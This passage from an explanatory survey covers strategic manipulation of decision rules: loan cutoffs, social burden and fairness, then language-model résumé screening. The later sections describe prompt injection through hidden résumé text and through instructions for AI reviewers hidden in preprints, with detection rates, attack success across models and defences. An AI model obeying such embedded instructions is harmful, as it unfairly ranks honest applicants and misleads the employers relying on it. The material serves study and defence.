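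Other methods don't need a detailed model of how people respond. If the institution knows a limit on how strongly people respond, it can use data from one rule to work out a range for the performative risk of similar rules. It can then discard many rules without trying them.

These methods have had little testing in real institutions. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has built a distribution map by putting a series of real rules into force and recording what happened. Most experiments add an invented response to an ordinary dataset. A real test is slow, expensive and sometimes unethical, and it shows how people respond only to the rules that the institution tried. Retraining to a stable point may also take so many rounds that it is practical only in a simulation. The survey offers no solution for an institution that has to learn from real people who adapt slowly. The Nairobi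 experiment tested rules on real people but did not involve repeated retraining.

Fybish and Susnjak also find that many proposed methods are supported only by theory or synthetic data. They put credit scoring in their highest category for both how strongly predictions affect the data and how serious the consequences are. In such cases, they advise against automatic retraining and recommend redesigning the system around the outcome the institution wants.

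### Lowering error by steering people

A rule with the lowest performative risk may still be harmful, because an institution can make its predictions more accurate by making people more predictable. In an example adapted from a coin-toss problem by Perdomo and colleagues, a bank has two groups of borrowers who are exactly alike, and half of each group would repay at the usual interest rate. The bank charges more to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. For each percentage point that the bank's predicted repayment rate is above or below 50%, the actual rate moves 0.6 points from 50% in the same direction.

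Suppose the bank starts by predicting that 60% of the first group and 40% of the second will repay. In fact, 56% and 44% repay, and retraining gradually brings both predictions to 50%. This stable point treats the groups equally and predicts their repayment rates correctly, but its average squared error is 0.25, and any other predictions would have a lower error. If the bank predicts that everyone in the first group and nobody in the second will repay, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second repay. The squared error falls to 0.20, but only because the bank's predictions have caused more people in the second group to default.

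Fybish and Susnjak warn that retraining can lead to the stable point with the highest performative risk, as it does here. Yet most people would prefer that point to the rule with the lowest risk. An institution should therefore measure success by what happens to people as well as by how accurately it predicts their behavior.

Kehrenberg and colleagues give a similar warning about election forecasts. A forecaster could model how voters will react to a forecast and adjust it accordingly. The adjusted forecast might be more accurate, but they advise against this because a forecast should be simple enough to audit and free of attempts to manipulate voters.

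### Performative power

How much an institution can gain by steering people depends on how far it can move them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

P = sup_f (1/|U|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here U is the set of people, z(u) is person u's current data, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action f. The firm's power is the largest change, averaged over everyone, that any one action would cause, so the measured effect of any single action is a lower limit on that power.

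In the loan example, a cutoff of 60 makes a fifth of applicants raise their scores by an average of ten points. The average increase across all applicants is two points, and no other single cutoff produces a larger one. If the lender could set a separate cutoff for each applicant, it could make everyone with a score up to 80 add 20 points, and those above 80 add somewhat less. The average increase would then be 18 points. Personalised rules can therefore give a firm much more power over the same people.

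Competition reduces this power. If applicants could get a loan worth 1.5 elsewhere without changing their scores, the lender's loan would be worth only 0.5 more to them. They would raise their scores by at most five points, and the lender's power would fall from 2 to 0.125. Hardt and colleagues show that two firms offering perfect substitutes can be enough to reduce performative power to zero.

"Performative Power" proves that a firm with little power to change people's behaviour can gain little by steering them, so it may as well fit its rule to current data. A regulator can estimate this power from experiments or from observed changes in a firm's system, without defining the firm's market or knowing its objective. But a high estimate doesn't prove that the firm is doing harm, since a school that persuades many pupils to study would also score highly.

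### Predicting what will happen under each action

Some institutions predict an outcome so that they can try to prevent it. For example, Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which pupils may not graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, the original predictions look wrong. A model retrained on the results may then rate similar pupils as low risk, and the school may stop helping them.

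A conditional forecast gives a separate prediction for each action, such as the chance of graduating with tutoring and without it, so it can be right even when the forecast affects which action is taken. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses Covid-19 as an example. Suppose there will be many cases unless the government imposes social distancing, which it does only if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%. A high forecast then leads to few cases and a low one leads to many, so no single forecast can be right. The conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does.

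Forecasting the outcome separately for each possible action works if the forecast F affects the outcome Y only through the action A, and nothing else influences both A and Y. In symbols, P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A), where do(F) means that someone issues forecast F. A bank can do this by predicting default separately for each interest rate. It needs some variation in the rates it charges similar people, or it can't learn from its records what a different rate would do. These forecasts don't stop applicants from gaming the features that the bank uses to make them.

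A forecaster rewarded for accuracy can still score better by lying. Suppose 60% of a group of pupils would graduate with tutoring and 5% without it, and the school chooses whichever option has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster would lead the school to provide tutoring, and the forecast would have an average squared error of 0.24. A dishonest one could claim that nobody would graduate with tutoring, so the school would not provide it, and the 5% forecast would have an average squared error of only 0.0475. Nobody would discover the lie, because no pupils would be tutored.

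Boeken and colleagues prove that standard scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts in such settings, and they give two remedies. The school can pay the forecaster partly for the result it wants, such as more pupils graduating, and partly for accuracy. It can also score only the gap between the forecast and the true chance, so that an honest forecast of 60% scores as well as an honest forecast of 5%. The school can't observe the true chance, but it can estimate the squared gap from two pupils with the same chance of graduating. If f is the forecast and y₁ and y₂ are 1 for pupils who graduate and 0 for those who don't, (f − y₁)(f − y₂) equals the squared gap on average, provided the two results are independent.

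## Checking who bears the cost

In the loan example, a lender that raises its cutoff to 80 makes no errors, so its accuracy figures don't show a problem. But half of the qualified applicants, those who started between 60 and 80, now have to pay for points to get a loan they would have repaid anyway. They pay 1 on average, which is half of what approval is worth to them. With a cutoff of 60 they would pay nothing, but the lender's decisions would be less accurate.

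### Social burden

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) gives this expense a measure. The social burden of a rule f is the average cost that qualified people must pay to be accepted:

B₊(f) = E[min_{x′: f(x′)=1} c(x, x′) | y = 1].

In the loan example, the burden is (t − 60)²/800 for a cutoff t between 60 and 100. It is 0.125 at a cutoff of 70 and 0.5 at 80. Raising the cutoff from 60 to 61 prevents wrong approvals for 1% of applicants, and so does raising it from 79 to 80, but the second increase adds 39 times as much to the burden.

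Milli and colleagues prove that an institution can't avoid this trade-off if people can worsen their features without effort or expense but need more effort or money the further they raise their apparent chance of a good outcome. Every rule then has the same effect as a cutoff on that chance. To be more accurate than a rule that ignores gaming, the institution has to raise the cutoff, so qualified people below it need more effort or money to be accepted. The sensible cutoffs range from the one that ignores gaming to the fully strategy-robust one, which has the highest burden in that range.

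Retraining looks better when burden is counted as well as errors. A lender that starts with a cutoff of 60 and keeps retraining stops at 70, the stable cutoff with the most errors but also the lowest burden.

The measure counts the effort or money people would need to spend to be accepted, even if they decide not to spend it. Milli and colleagues prefer this approach because it doesn't depend on a theory of how people behave. The measure leaves out unqualified people because getting a loan they can't repay may harm them.

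### Two groups with unequal costs

Suppose a second group of applicants has the same spread of scores and also repays if they start at 60 or above. Each point costs them 0.2 instead of 0.1, perhaps because they have less money, less free time or nobody to advise them, so they can add only 10 points.

| Cutoff | Burden, first group | Burden, second group | First group wrongly approved | Second group wrongly approved | Qualified members of second group refused |
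|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| 70 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 5% | 0 | 12.5% |
| 80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The best cutoff is 80 for the first group and 70 for the second, so no single cutoff suits both. If the groups are the same size, every cutoff from 70 to 80 gives the wrong result to 5% of all applicants, and the lender's choice only determines who suffers or benefits from the errors. If the second group is a fifth of applicants, the error rate is 8% at a cutoff of 70 and 2% at 80. A lender that looks only at overall accuracy will therefore choose 80 and refuse a quarter of the smaller group's qualified members.

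*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that an institution that must use one rule for everyone, and chooses it sensibly, will wrongly accept only people from the group with lower costs and wrongly refuse only people from the group with higher costs. The result also holds when the rule uses several features, if costs are linear. Separate cutoffs for each group would remove these errors, but institutions can rarely set different standards by race or sex.

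The second group's burden is twice the first group's at every cutoff, so the gap between them widens as the cutoff rises. Milli and colleagues show more generally that if one group's costs are κ times the other's and qualified people in both groups have the same features, the gap is κ − 1 times the lower-cost group's burden.

A gap can also arise when costs are equal, if qualified members of one group tend to start with lower scores. For example, an employer may treat grammatical mistakes in an application as a sign of carelessness, although a careful applicant may make them because English is their second language. Milli and colleagues found that, in a set of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. When the researchers assumed that raising a score by a point cost everyone the same, the gap in burden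 grew with every increase in the cutoff. It grew faster when they assumed that each point cost Black borrowers more. Although the study used real scores and repayment records, it relied on assumed costs, so it shows which group a higher cutoff would burden more but not by how much.

### Subsidies that hurt the people who receive them

One remedy is to help the second group pay. Suppose the lender has a cutoff of 70 and offers to pay half of that group's costs. Members of both groups can now add 20 points, so the lender can raise the cutoff to 80 and make no errors.

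A member of the second group who started at 65 used to pay 1 to reach 70 and now pays 1.5 to reach 80, even with the subsidy. One who started at 75 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.5. No member of the group gains, and most of the qualified members who need the subsidy lose. Qualified members of the first group also pay more, and the lender stops approving that group's unqualified members. Only the lender can gain, if avoiding an error is worth more than 2 to it.

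Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the lender chooses the subsidy and cutoff that are best for itself. In one of their examples, with scores from 0 to 1, the lender pays 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises the cutoff from about 0.40 to 0.55. It then refuses some qualified members of that group, although it had approved all of them before. In another example, the subsidy hurts both groups even though the lender considers a wrong refusal twice as bad as a wrong approval.

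The result depends on the lender's cutoff before the subsidy. If the lender already used 80, the same subsidy would let in the qualified members who started between 60 and 70 and halve the costs of those between 70 and 80. Hu and colleagues suggest that a lender can avoid the harm by classifying people as it did before the subsidy. But if the lender in the loan example keeps its cutoff at 70, the subsidy lets in unqualified members of the second group and wrong approvals rise from 5% to 10% of all applicants, which few lenders would accept voluntarily.

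The lender could instead make gaming harder for the first group. Suppose that group's costs are low because of a paid trick, and checking documents makes the trick useless. Each point then costs everyone 0.2. With a cutoff of 70, the lender makes no errors in either group, and each group has a burden of 0.25. Compared with a cutoff of 80 and no checks, no qualified applicant is worse off, and the half who started between 60 and 80 are better off. This works only if the lender lowers the cutoff when it introduces the checks. Hu and colleagues also find cases where the lender and both groups would all do better on average if nobody could manipulate anything.

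### When a stricter rule helps the people it judges

All these results assume that people raise their scores only by gaming. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that research on strategic classification has mostly made this assumption, and has not studied how incentives change the share of each group that is really qualified.

Góis and colleagues consider what happens to people when the features are causal and an institution starts to anticipate their response. In the short term, people still lose on average, because the new rule is more demanding and accepts fewer of them. In the long term, they can gain if wrong approvals harm them enough. Let δ be the value of an approval and δ₂ the later harm from a wrong one, such as losing a house. People gain on average if

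δ₂ > (C + δ·L)/(I + S),

where C is the average increase in what they spend, L is the share who lose an approval, I is the share who switch from gaming to real improvement, and S is the share who escape a wrong approval.

In the loan example, nobody improves, so I is zero. Moving the cutoff from 60 to 80 leaves average spending unchanged, and the 20% who lose an approval also avoid a bad loan. The harm from a bad loan must therefore exceed 2, the full value of an approval. Even then, the gain goes to people who would have defaulted, while qualified applicants spend more. Real improvement adds to I without adding to L, so the necessary harm can be less than the value of an approval, as in Góis and colleagues' causal example.

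Causal features alone are not enough to support the argument. The long-term result assumes that the institution can find the best rule, and the worked example relies on the conditions of the zero-error theorem, including that people have the means to improve enough to make a good outcome certain. The supporting tests used simulated responses. The long-term result also describes the average person, so a group can be worse off even if the result holds.

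Suppose the score is causal and the lender uses a cutoff of 60. Members of the first group who start at 40 or above improve and repay, but in the second group only those who start at 50 or above can afford to. The lender approves 60% of the first group and 50% of the second without making any errors. Its records appear to show that a smaller share of the second group deserves loans, when some of its members could not afford to improve. Hu and colleagues warn that, for this reason, real improvement can make inequality harder to challenge. A subsidy works much better in this case. If the lender halves the second group's costs, members who start between 40 and 50 improve and repay, and the lender has no reason to raise the cutoff.

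### Building fairness into the rule

An institution can also include fairness in the objective it uses to choose a rule. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) minimises the error rate of whichever group has the highest one, and gives an efficient algorithm for separable costs and a small number of groups. In the two-group loan example, this method would set the cutoff at 75, with an error rate of 5% in both groups. But equal error rates can hide very unequal treatment. Here, the first group's errors are loans its members should not have received, while the second group's are refusals of people who would have repaid.

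A fairness constraint can also backfire if the institution fits it to records from before people manipulated their scores. Suppose one group's scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100 and another's from 0 to 80, and everyone can add 20 points. On the old records, a cutoff of 60 approves 80% of the first group and 25% of the second. A cutoff of 70 approves 60% and 12.5%, which narrows the gap from 55 percentage points to 47.5. Once people respond, the cutoff of 60 approves 100% and 50%, while the cutoff of 70 approves 100% and 37.5%. The cutoff of 70, which looked fairer, now has the wider gap, 62.5 points instead of 50, because everyone it would have excluded from the first group has raised their score enough to pass.

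*Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) calls this a fairness reversal. For rules with a single score, the paper proves under fairly mild conditions that a reversal occurs for some range of manipulation budgets if and only if the fair rule has a higher cutoff than the ordinary one. Reversals were also common in its experiments with several datasets and learning methods. An institution should therefore test a fairness constraint on the features people will show after they respond to the rule. Hiding the constraint is a poor substitute because secrecy provably makes both groups spend more on manipulation in the model of Lv and colleagues.

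Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, compare individuals instead of groups. With a cutoff of 80, an applicant who starts at 60 incurs a cost of 2 and gets a loan, while one who starts at 59.9 incurs no cost and is refused. They prove that any fixed cutoff that separates people at all creates a jump like this. They propose drawing the cutoff at random from a range, with a limit on how likely any small part of the range can be, so that people with similar scores have similar chances of approval and similar expected costs.

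In a test with simulated applicants based on American credit scores, this method made approval chances change far more gradually, with little loss of accuracy. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.986 to 0.975. On data about law students and the bar exam, it fell further, from 0.68 to between 0.55 and 0.59. The method is also fair only until the institution randomly draws its cutoff. People in this model respond after the draw, when some of them are just out of reach of the cutoff.

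### Comparing the burden before and after a defence

An institution can check a proposed defence with the following steps:

1. Choose the groups to compare. Include differences that affect manipulation costs, such as income or access to an adviser, as well as legally protected characteristics.
2. Find out where qualified people in each group start. Use records from before the rule was known or from a randomly chosen group that the rule doesn't affect. Current records show scores that people have already raised, and they don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid.
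3. Estimate what it costs each group to change each feature.
4. For the current rule and the proposed one, calculate each group's burden, the share of its qualified members who would be refused, and the share of its unqualified members who would be approved.
5. Make the same calculations for alternatives, such as a lower cutoff, better verification or human review of doubtful cases.
6. Introduce the defence on a small scale and repeat the measurements. Also count how many people in each group apply, because some qualified people will give up before the institution has any record of them.

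The fourth step may show that the institution should tolerate some gaming. In the original loan example, with only the first group, let H be the total harm that a wrong approval does to the lender, the borrower and anyone else. The cutoff that minimises this harm plus what qualified applicants spend is 60 + 10H, up to a maximum of 80. If H is 1, the best cutoff is 70, and the lender should accept that 10% of applicants will get loans they can't repay. If H is 2 or more, the lender should set the cutoff at 80, which stops all the gaming. Including the second group weakens the case for a cutoff above 70, because every extra point also refuses more of that group's qualified members.

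Milli and colleagues give the example of an organisation that distributes disaster aid. The people who most need help may find it very hard to change what the system records about them, so a strict rule would be cruel. But ignoring gaming would also be harmful, because aid that goes to people who game the rule is no longer available to others. Milli and colleagues recommend a cutoff between these two extremes.

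Tolerating gaming is easiest to justify when a wrong approval does little harm and doesn't take a place from someone else. It is also unfair, because people who can game a rule easily benefit most. With a cutoff of 60, the lender wrongly approves twice as many members of the first group as of the second. An institution that can make gaming harder without making honest applications harder should do that before it decides how much gaming to accept.

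## Screening written applications with a language model

An employer with thousands of applications may ask a language model, a program that reads and writes text and follows written instructions, to score or rank them. Applicants then have the same reason as the borrowers in the loan example to change what they show, but text is harder to protect from manipulation than a credit score. A lender knows which features its rule uses, while an employer can't list everything in a cover letter that might affect a model's score, so it can't estimate how hard each change would be for an applicant to make.

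Rewriting also takes little effort, because another language model can do it in seconds. If raising a score were as easy in the loan example, every borrower would show a score of 60 or more. An applicant can also write a sentence that the model treats as one of its instructions. This changes the decision rule itself, whereas a borrower can change only the number that goes into the lender's rule.

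### Polishing, inventing and instructing

Honest polishing improves the wording and layout of true statements. Careers advisers recommend it, and an employer that objects to it would also have to object to applicants getting the same help from a friend.

Other applicants add qualifications. Some invent experience and include it in the visible text. Others hide a list of skills, true or false, in text that software extracts from the file but a person can't see.

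Applicants can hide instructions in an application that tell the model what verdict to give. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Some use the same term for hidden qualifications, so a headline about "injected" résumés may mostly concern hidden lists of skills. Although the method comes from computer security, the applicant wants a favourable decision, like anyone else an AI system judges.

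### What a cover letter used to show

Suppose applicants would spend up to two hours on a tailored letter to improve their chances. A good programmer who understands the job can write one in an hour, while a weak one would need three. Only the good programmer will write one, so the employer can use the letter to tell them apart, even if the job involves no writing. Once a language model can produce the letter in seconds, both applicants send one and the employer learns nothing from it.

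Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this change in coding jobs on Freelancer.com. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job advertisement, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on the proposal. Before language models became common, a one-standard-deviation better fit improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, on a site where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value fit, since better-fitting proposals took more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

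Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for a proposal that fitted the job well, and the fit no longer predicted whether the worker they hired would succeed. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that fitted best had taken less effort than the others.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the earlier market and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so they were hired less often when employers had to choose mainly on price. Profiles and reputation scores were a poor substitute for proposals because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

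The change in what proposals predicted was observed in real hiring, but the shifts in who got hired come from the simulation. The simulation holds everything else fixed, although language models may have made some of these programmers more productive.

### Judges that prefer certain models' writing

Polishing may also help some applicants more than others for reasons unrelated to quality. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) compared résumés written by a model with equivalent ones written by people or other models, and found that models acting as judges tend to favour their own writing. An applicant who happens to use the employer's model therefore has an advantage over an equally qualified applicant who uses another model or none. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) also reports preferences that don't depend on the candidate's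 quality.

An employer can test for this bias before it uses a model to screen applicants. It can have several language models rewrite a set of real résumés without changing the facts, then compare the scores the screening model gives to the versions of each résumé. If those scores differ by more than the gap between a typical accepted and rejected applicant, the employer would be selecting people partly for their choice of software.

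### A second draft for every applicant

*Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy for unequal access to good writing tools. The employer uses its own model to rewrite every résumé, scores both versions and counts the higher score.

The idea came from a small test with 50 qualified and 50 unqualified résumés. For a product manager's job, the best models available at the time raised the scores of unqualified résumés to about the level of qualified résumés written without a model. Cheaper models made little difference. Running a résumé through the same model again changed it much less than the first time. A rewrite by a good model should therefore do little for someone who has already used one, but a lot for someone who hasn't.

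Suppose two equally qualified applicants would both miss the cutoff with their own drafts. One pays for a model that gets such a résumé over the cutoff 60% of the time, and the other uses a free model that does so 20% of the time. If the employer's model then redrafts each résumé and succeeds half the time, the first applicant's chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%, and the second's to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. This halves the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 20. Under the paper's assumptions, each further draft would halve it again.

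The employer in this theory wants to accept as many qualified people as possible without accepting anyone unqualified. If its model is no better than the best one applicants use, it can add the second draft without raising its cutoff, because some unqualified people already had writing at least that good. But the proof that repeated drafts remove the gap entirely assumes the employer's model is at least as good as the best one applicants use. Both conditions hold only if the two models are equally good, and the employer usually doesn't know what applicants are using.

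Cohen and colleagues tested the scheme on 520 real résumés from designers and project managers. They gave a random half of the applicants GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, and gave the other half either a weaker model or none. When the other half had no model, the scheme raised the share of qualified people accepted for a design job from 22% to 38% and cut the gap between the two halves from 27 percentage points to about 1. For a project manager's job, the share rose only from 11% to 14%, and the gap fell from 10 points to 5. When the other half had a free model almost as good as GPT-4o, the gap was already small and the scheme barely changed it.

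The scoring software in this test compared the words in the résumé with those in the job description, so the result may not carry over to a language model acting as judge. The scheme might work better with a model that favors its own style, since every applicant's draft would be in that style. But it can't restore the information that Galdin and Silbert found in proposals people wrote themselves. It can also make hidden text more harmful, because the employer's model could copy skills listed in that text into the new draft.

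### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

For *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (USENIX Security Symposium, 2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for hidden text. Of these, 83,277 came from a service that matches applicants with jobs, between July 2024 and November 2025, and 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems, between July 2019 and December 2025.

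The researchers built two detectors. The rule-based detector checks all the text in a PDF for signs that a person couldn't see it, such as tiny type or a colour close to the background. It sends only the suspicious excerpts to a language model, which judges whether they look like manipulation or a formatting accident. The image-based detector gives a model pictures of the pages and all the text that software extracts from the file, and has it identify which text is missing from the pictures.

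Both detectors processed 62,029 of the résumés from the matching service. The researchers then checked some of the results by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image-based only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Based on these checks, about 86% of the rule-based detector's flags were correct, compared with 93% for the image-based detector. False alarms included decorative text and leftovers from document conversion. The image-based detector sometimes flagged visible text as hidden. Running it on the whole collection would also have cost about $2,680, compared with about $20 for the rule-based detector, so the researchers used the rule-based one for their main results.

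The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. If 86% of those flags were correct, about 1,750 résumés contained hidden text. Zhang and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because the detector can miss hidden text, but they checked only 100 unflagged résumés, too few to show how many it missed. Even if 3% of the unflagged résumés had contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would have had about a 5% chance of including none of them.

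Hidden qualifications with no instructions appeared in 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching service and 95.7% of those in the tracking systems. Hidden lists of skills were the most common, and some applicants had copied the requirements from the job advertisement. Applicants were already hiding qualifications in 2019, before language-model screening, probably to target software that searched for keywords.

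In the tracking systems, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. The share in the matching service recently fell similarly, from about 1.5% to 1.0%. The researchers suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of detection caused the fall, but they did not test either explanation.

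*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), an article from Duke University, emphasises that the number of résumés with hidden hacks rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The share of résumés with such hacks fell by about a third over that period, so the total number of résumés must have grown roughly tenfold. An employer may well have more hacked résumés to deal with, even though the average applicant had become less likely to send one.

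The study did not measure whether hidden text helped anyone get an interview. The data contained no hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test live systems. Some applicants may not have known about the text, because they had used a template that already contained it.

#### Why general detectors failed

Zhang and colleagues also tried three general detectors for prompt injection on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. Two detectors found only seven and five of the 100. The third found 87, but it flagged well over 9,000 résumés in total. These detectors look for wording that resembles an instruction, and a hidden list of programming languages reads like any other part of a résumé. The list is suspicious because a person can't see it, and a detector can't determine that from the text alone.

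Wording is more useful for detecting hidden instructions, which are rarer. Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026), in *RAPIDS*, describe a detector at the job site Indeed that uses a small model to pick out suspicious résumés and a larger one to check them. They estimate that at least 0.01% of Indeed's résumés contain hidden instructions. In the hireEZ data, the rates are about 0.04% for the tracking systems and 0.11% for the matching service, so the two studies' estimates for hidden instructions are closer than their headline rates of 0.01% and 1%.

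### When one applicant manipulates, and when most do

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested how much an applicant can gain by adding a line to their résumé. They asked language models to rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. Some résumés had an added line that gave no new qualifications but either praised the candidate or told the model how to rank them.

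When all ten candidates were equally qualified and only one added a line, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up by about four places, whether the line was praise or an instruction. GPT-4o-mini moved the candidate up by 0.6 places for praise and 2.4 for an instruction. A candidate among ten equals has an average rank of 5.5 and can therefore gain at most 4.5 places on average, so the gain from DeepSeek-V3.2 was nearly the largest possible.

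The gain shrank as more candidates added the line, and almost disappeared once about eight in ten did. Much of this decline follows from arithmetic. If *k* of *n* equally qualified candidates manipulate and take the top *k* places, each rises by (*n* − *k*)/2 places on average. In a pool of ten, a lone manipulator rises 4.5 places on average, eight manipulators rise one place each, and if all ten manipulate, the average gain is zero.

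Widespread manipulation can still harm honest candidates. If eight candidates took the top eight places this way, the two honest ones would fall by four places on average. The collapse also depends on ranking. If an employer interviews everyone above a fixed score, manipulators don't compete for limited places, so all of them could pass, as in the loan example.

Baxi and colleagues also tested a pool of five candidates with ten years of experience and five with five years. They conclude that differences in quality make manipulation less effective on average. But when one of the less experienced candidates added an instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up an average of 6.5 places. Even if the five weaker candidates started in the bottom five places, their average rank would be eighth, so the manipulator typically finished first or second, ahead of candidates with twice the experience.

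Both models are now old. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models, including the more recent MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on synthetic résumés for 14 kinds of job. Without protection, three of the four often followed instructions hidden in a résumé. The study included none of the leading closed models, which may behave differently.

#### The commonest trick may be the weakest

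Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, compared several tricks on nine models, some at more than one setting, making twelve set-ups in all. In ten of these, hidden keywords raised the ratings of only 7% to 23% of candidates, but text that misrepresented the job's requirements raised the ratings of between a third and nearly all of the candidates across the set-ups.

Real applicants seem to prefer hiding a list of skills in their résumés, the trick that works least well on most language models. They may be aiming at an earlier step, since many systems sort a résumé into fields and match keywords before any model judges it. A hidden list of skills can affect that step directly, while a hidden instruction may never reach the model.

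How easily a model is manipulated also depends on how much it reasons. GPT-5 Mini raised the ratings of about 95% of manipulating candidates when it did minimal reasoning, but only about 20% when it reasoned at length. An employer that chooses minimal reasoning to save money could lose much of its protection against manipulation.

### Instructions hidden in research papers

Academic authors have tried the same thing on peer reviewers. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints, papers posted online before formal publication, contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. The authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries.

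The organisers of ICML, a large machine learning conference, responded that month by calling such instructions scientific misconduct. ICML had barred reviewers from using language models to write reviews, so the trick could work only on a reviewer who was also breaking the rules. The organisers compared the trick to offering a bribe, which is misconduct by the author even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it.

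One author told Nikkei that the hidden text was meant to counter lazy reviewers who rely on AI. But text meant to catch those reviewers doesn't need to ask for praise. It could ask the model to include an unusual phrase in its review, which would identify the review as machine-written without helping the author. A conference could add this instruction to every paper itself.

### Choosing defences

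The easiest defence against hidden text is to give the model only what a person can see. An employer can turn each page into an image and read the text from that, or remove any extracted text that isn't visible on the page. This removes hidden lists of skills as well as hidden instructions. The employer doesn't have to decide what the applicant intended, and someone who unknowingly used a template with hidden text is still considered for the job.

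Rejecting everyone a detector flags is much riskier. On real résumés, one version of Indeed's detector caught 165 of 168 with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged three of 1,777 without them. If one résumé in 10,000 contained such instructions, then in a million résumés the detector would catch about 98 of the 100 that had them and wrongly flag about 1,700 honest applicants. The real number of wrongful flags could be lower, because the honest résumés in the test may have been harder to judge than usual. Even so, a person should look at each flagged résumé before the employer rejects anyone.

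Telling a model to reject cheats has a similar drawback. Mu and colleagues found that such a warning reduced successful manipulation by 10.1 percentage points but increased false rejections by 12.5 points. Training a model to recognise foreign instructions worked better, reducing successful manipulation by 15.4 points and increasing false rejections by 10.4 points.

#### Separating data from instructions

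Removing hidden text doesn't stop an applicant from putting an instruction in plain view. The employer can also tell the model to treat everything in the résumé as evidence rather than instructions, and mark where the résumé begins and ends. One marking method replaces every space in the résumé with an unusual character, so that even a single sentence is identifiable as part of the résumé.

Roy and colleagues report that separating résumé text in this way can reduce compliance with hidden instructions from about 96% to under 6%. The result depended heavily on the model. A warning plus marked text worked well for MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a warning alone was enough for GPT-OSS-120B. Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following the instructions even when the text was marked. An employer should therefore test the exact model and settings it will use, and repeat the test when either changes. Roy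 and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks, but real applicants can try new wording once a defence becomes known.

In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) reports that marking résumé text to separate it from instructions stopped every attack in a test on 104 documents. But the judge was a simulation designed to ignore instructions inside the marked text, so the test couldn't show whether a real model would ignore them.

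An employer can also check the model's reasons. Roy and colleagues found 93 cases in which an attack reversed a decision, and in all of them the model's justification had a new fault, such as a false claim that the candidate met a requirement. If the model must point to evidence for each requirement, a person or a separate program can check whether the résumé contains it. This check wouldn't catch a job the candidate invented, because the résumé would support the claim.

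#### Fields, tests and interviews

Structured fields can replace much of the free text. The employer asks for particular facts, such as years of experience and professional licences, and applies a published rule to the answers. The employer then has a fixed list of features again, and can estimate how easily people can fake each one and verify those that matter. Polished writing no longer raises an applicant's score, and applicants have little chance of using a number field to give the model instructions. But if a language model fills in the fields from a résumé, qualifications listed in hidden text can still end up in them. The form also leaves out people whose experience doesn't fit its categories.

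A supervised work sample or an interview can replace some of the information that letters have lost, because applicants need ability to do well on it. A work sample that applicants complete at home has the same weakness as a cover letter, unless the job itself allows them to use AI. Recruiting News Network's *AI Has Broken Hiring. Here's How to Fix It* reports that Google and McKinsey have brought back in-person interviews for some candidates. This shows that large employers are worried, but it doesn't show how much their hiring has improved.

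A later interview does little to discourage applicants from manipulating their written applications. In the loan example, an unqualified applicant who expected to fail a second check had less reason to pay for extra points. But rewriting a résumé takes almost no money or effort, so even a small chance of passing the interview makes it worthwhile.

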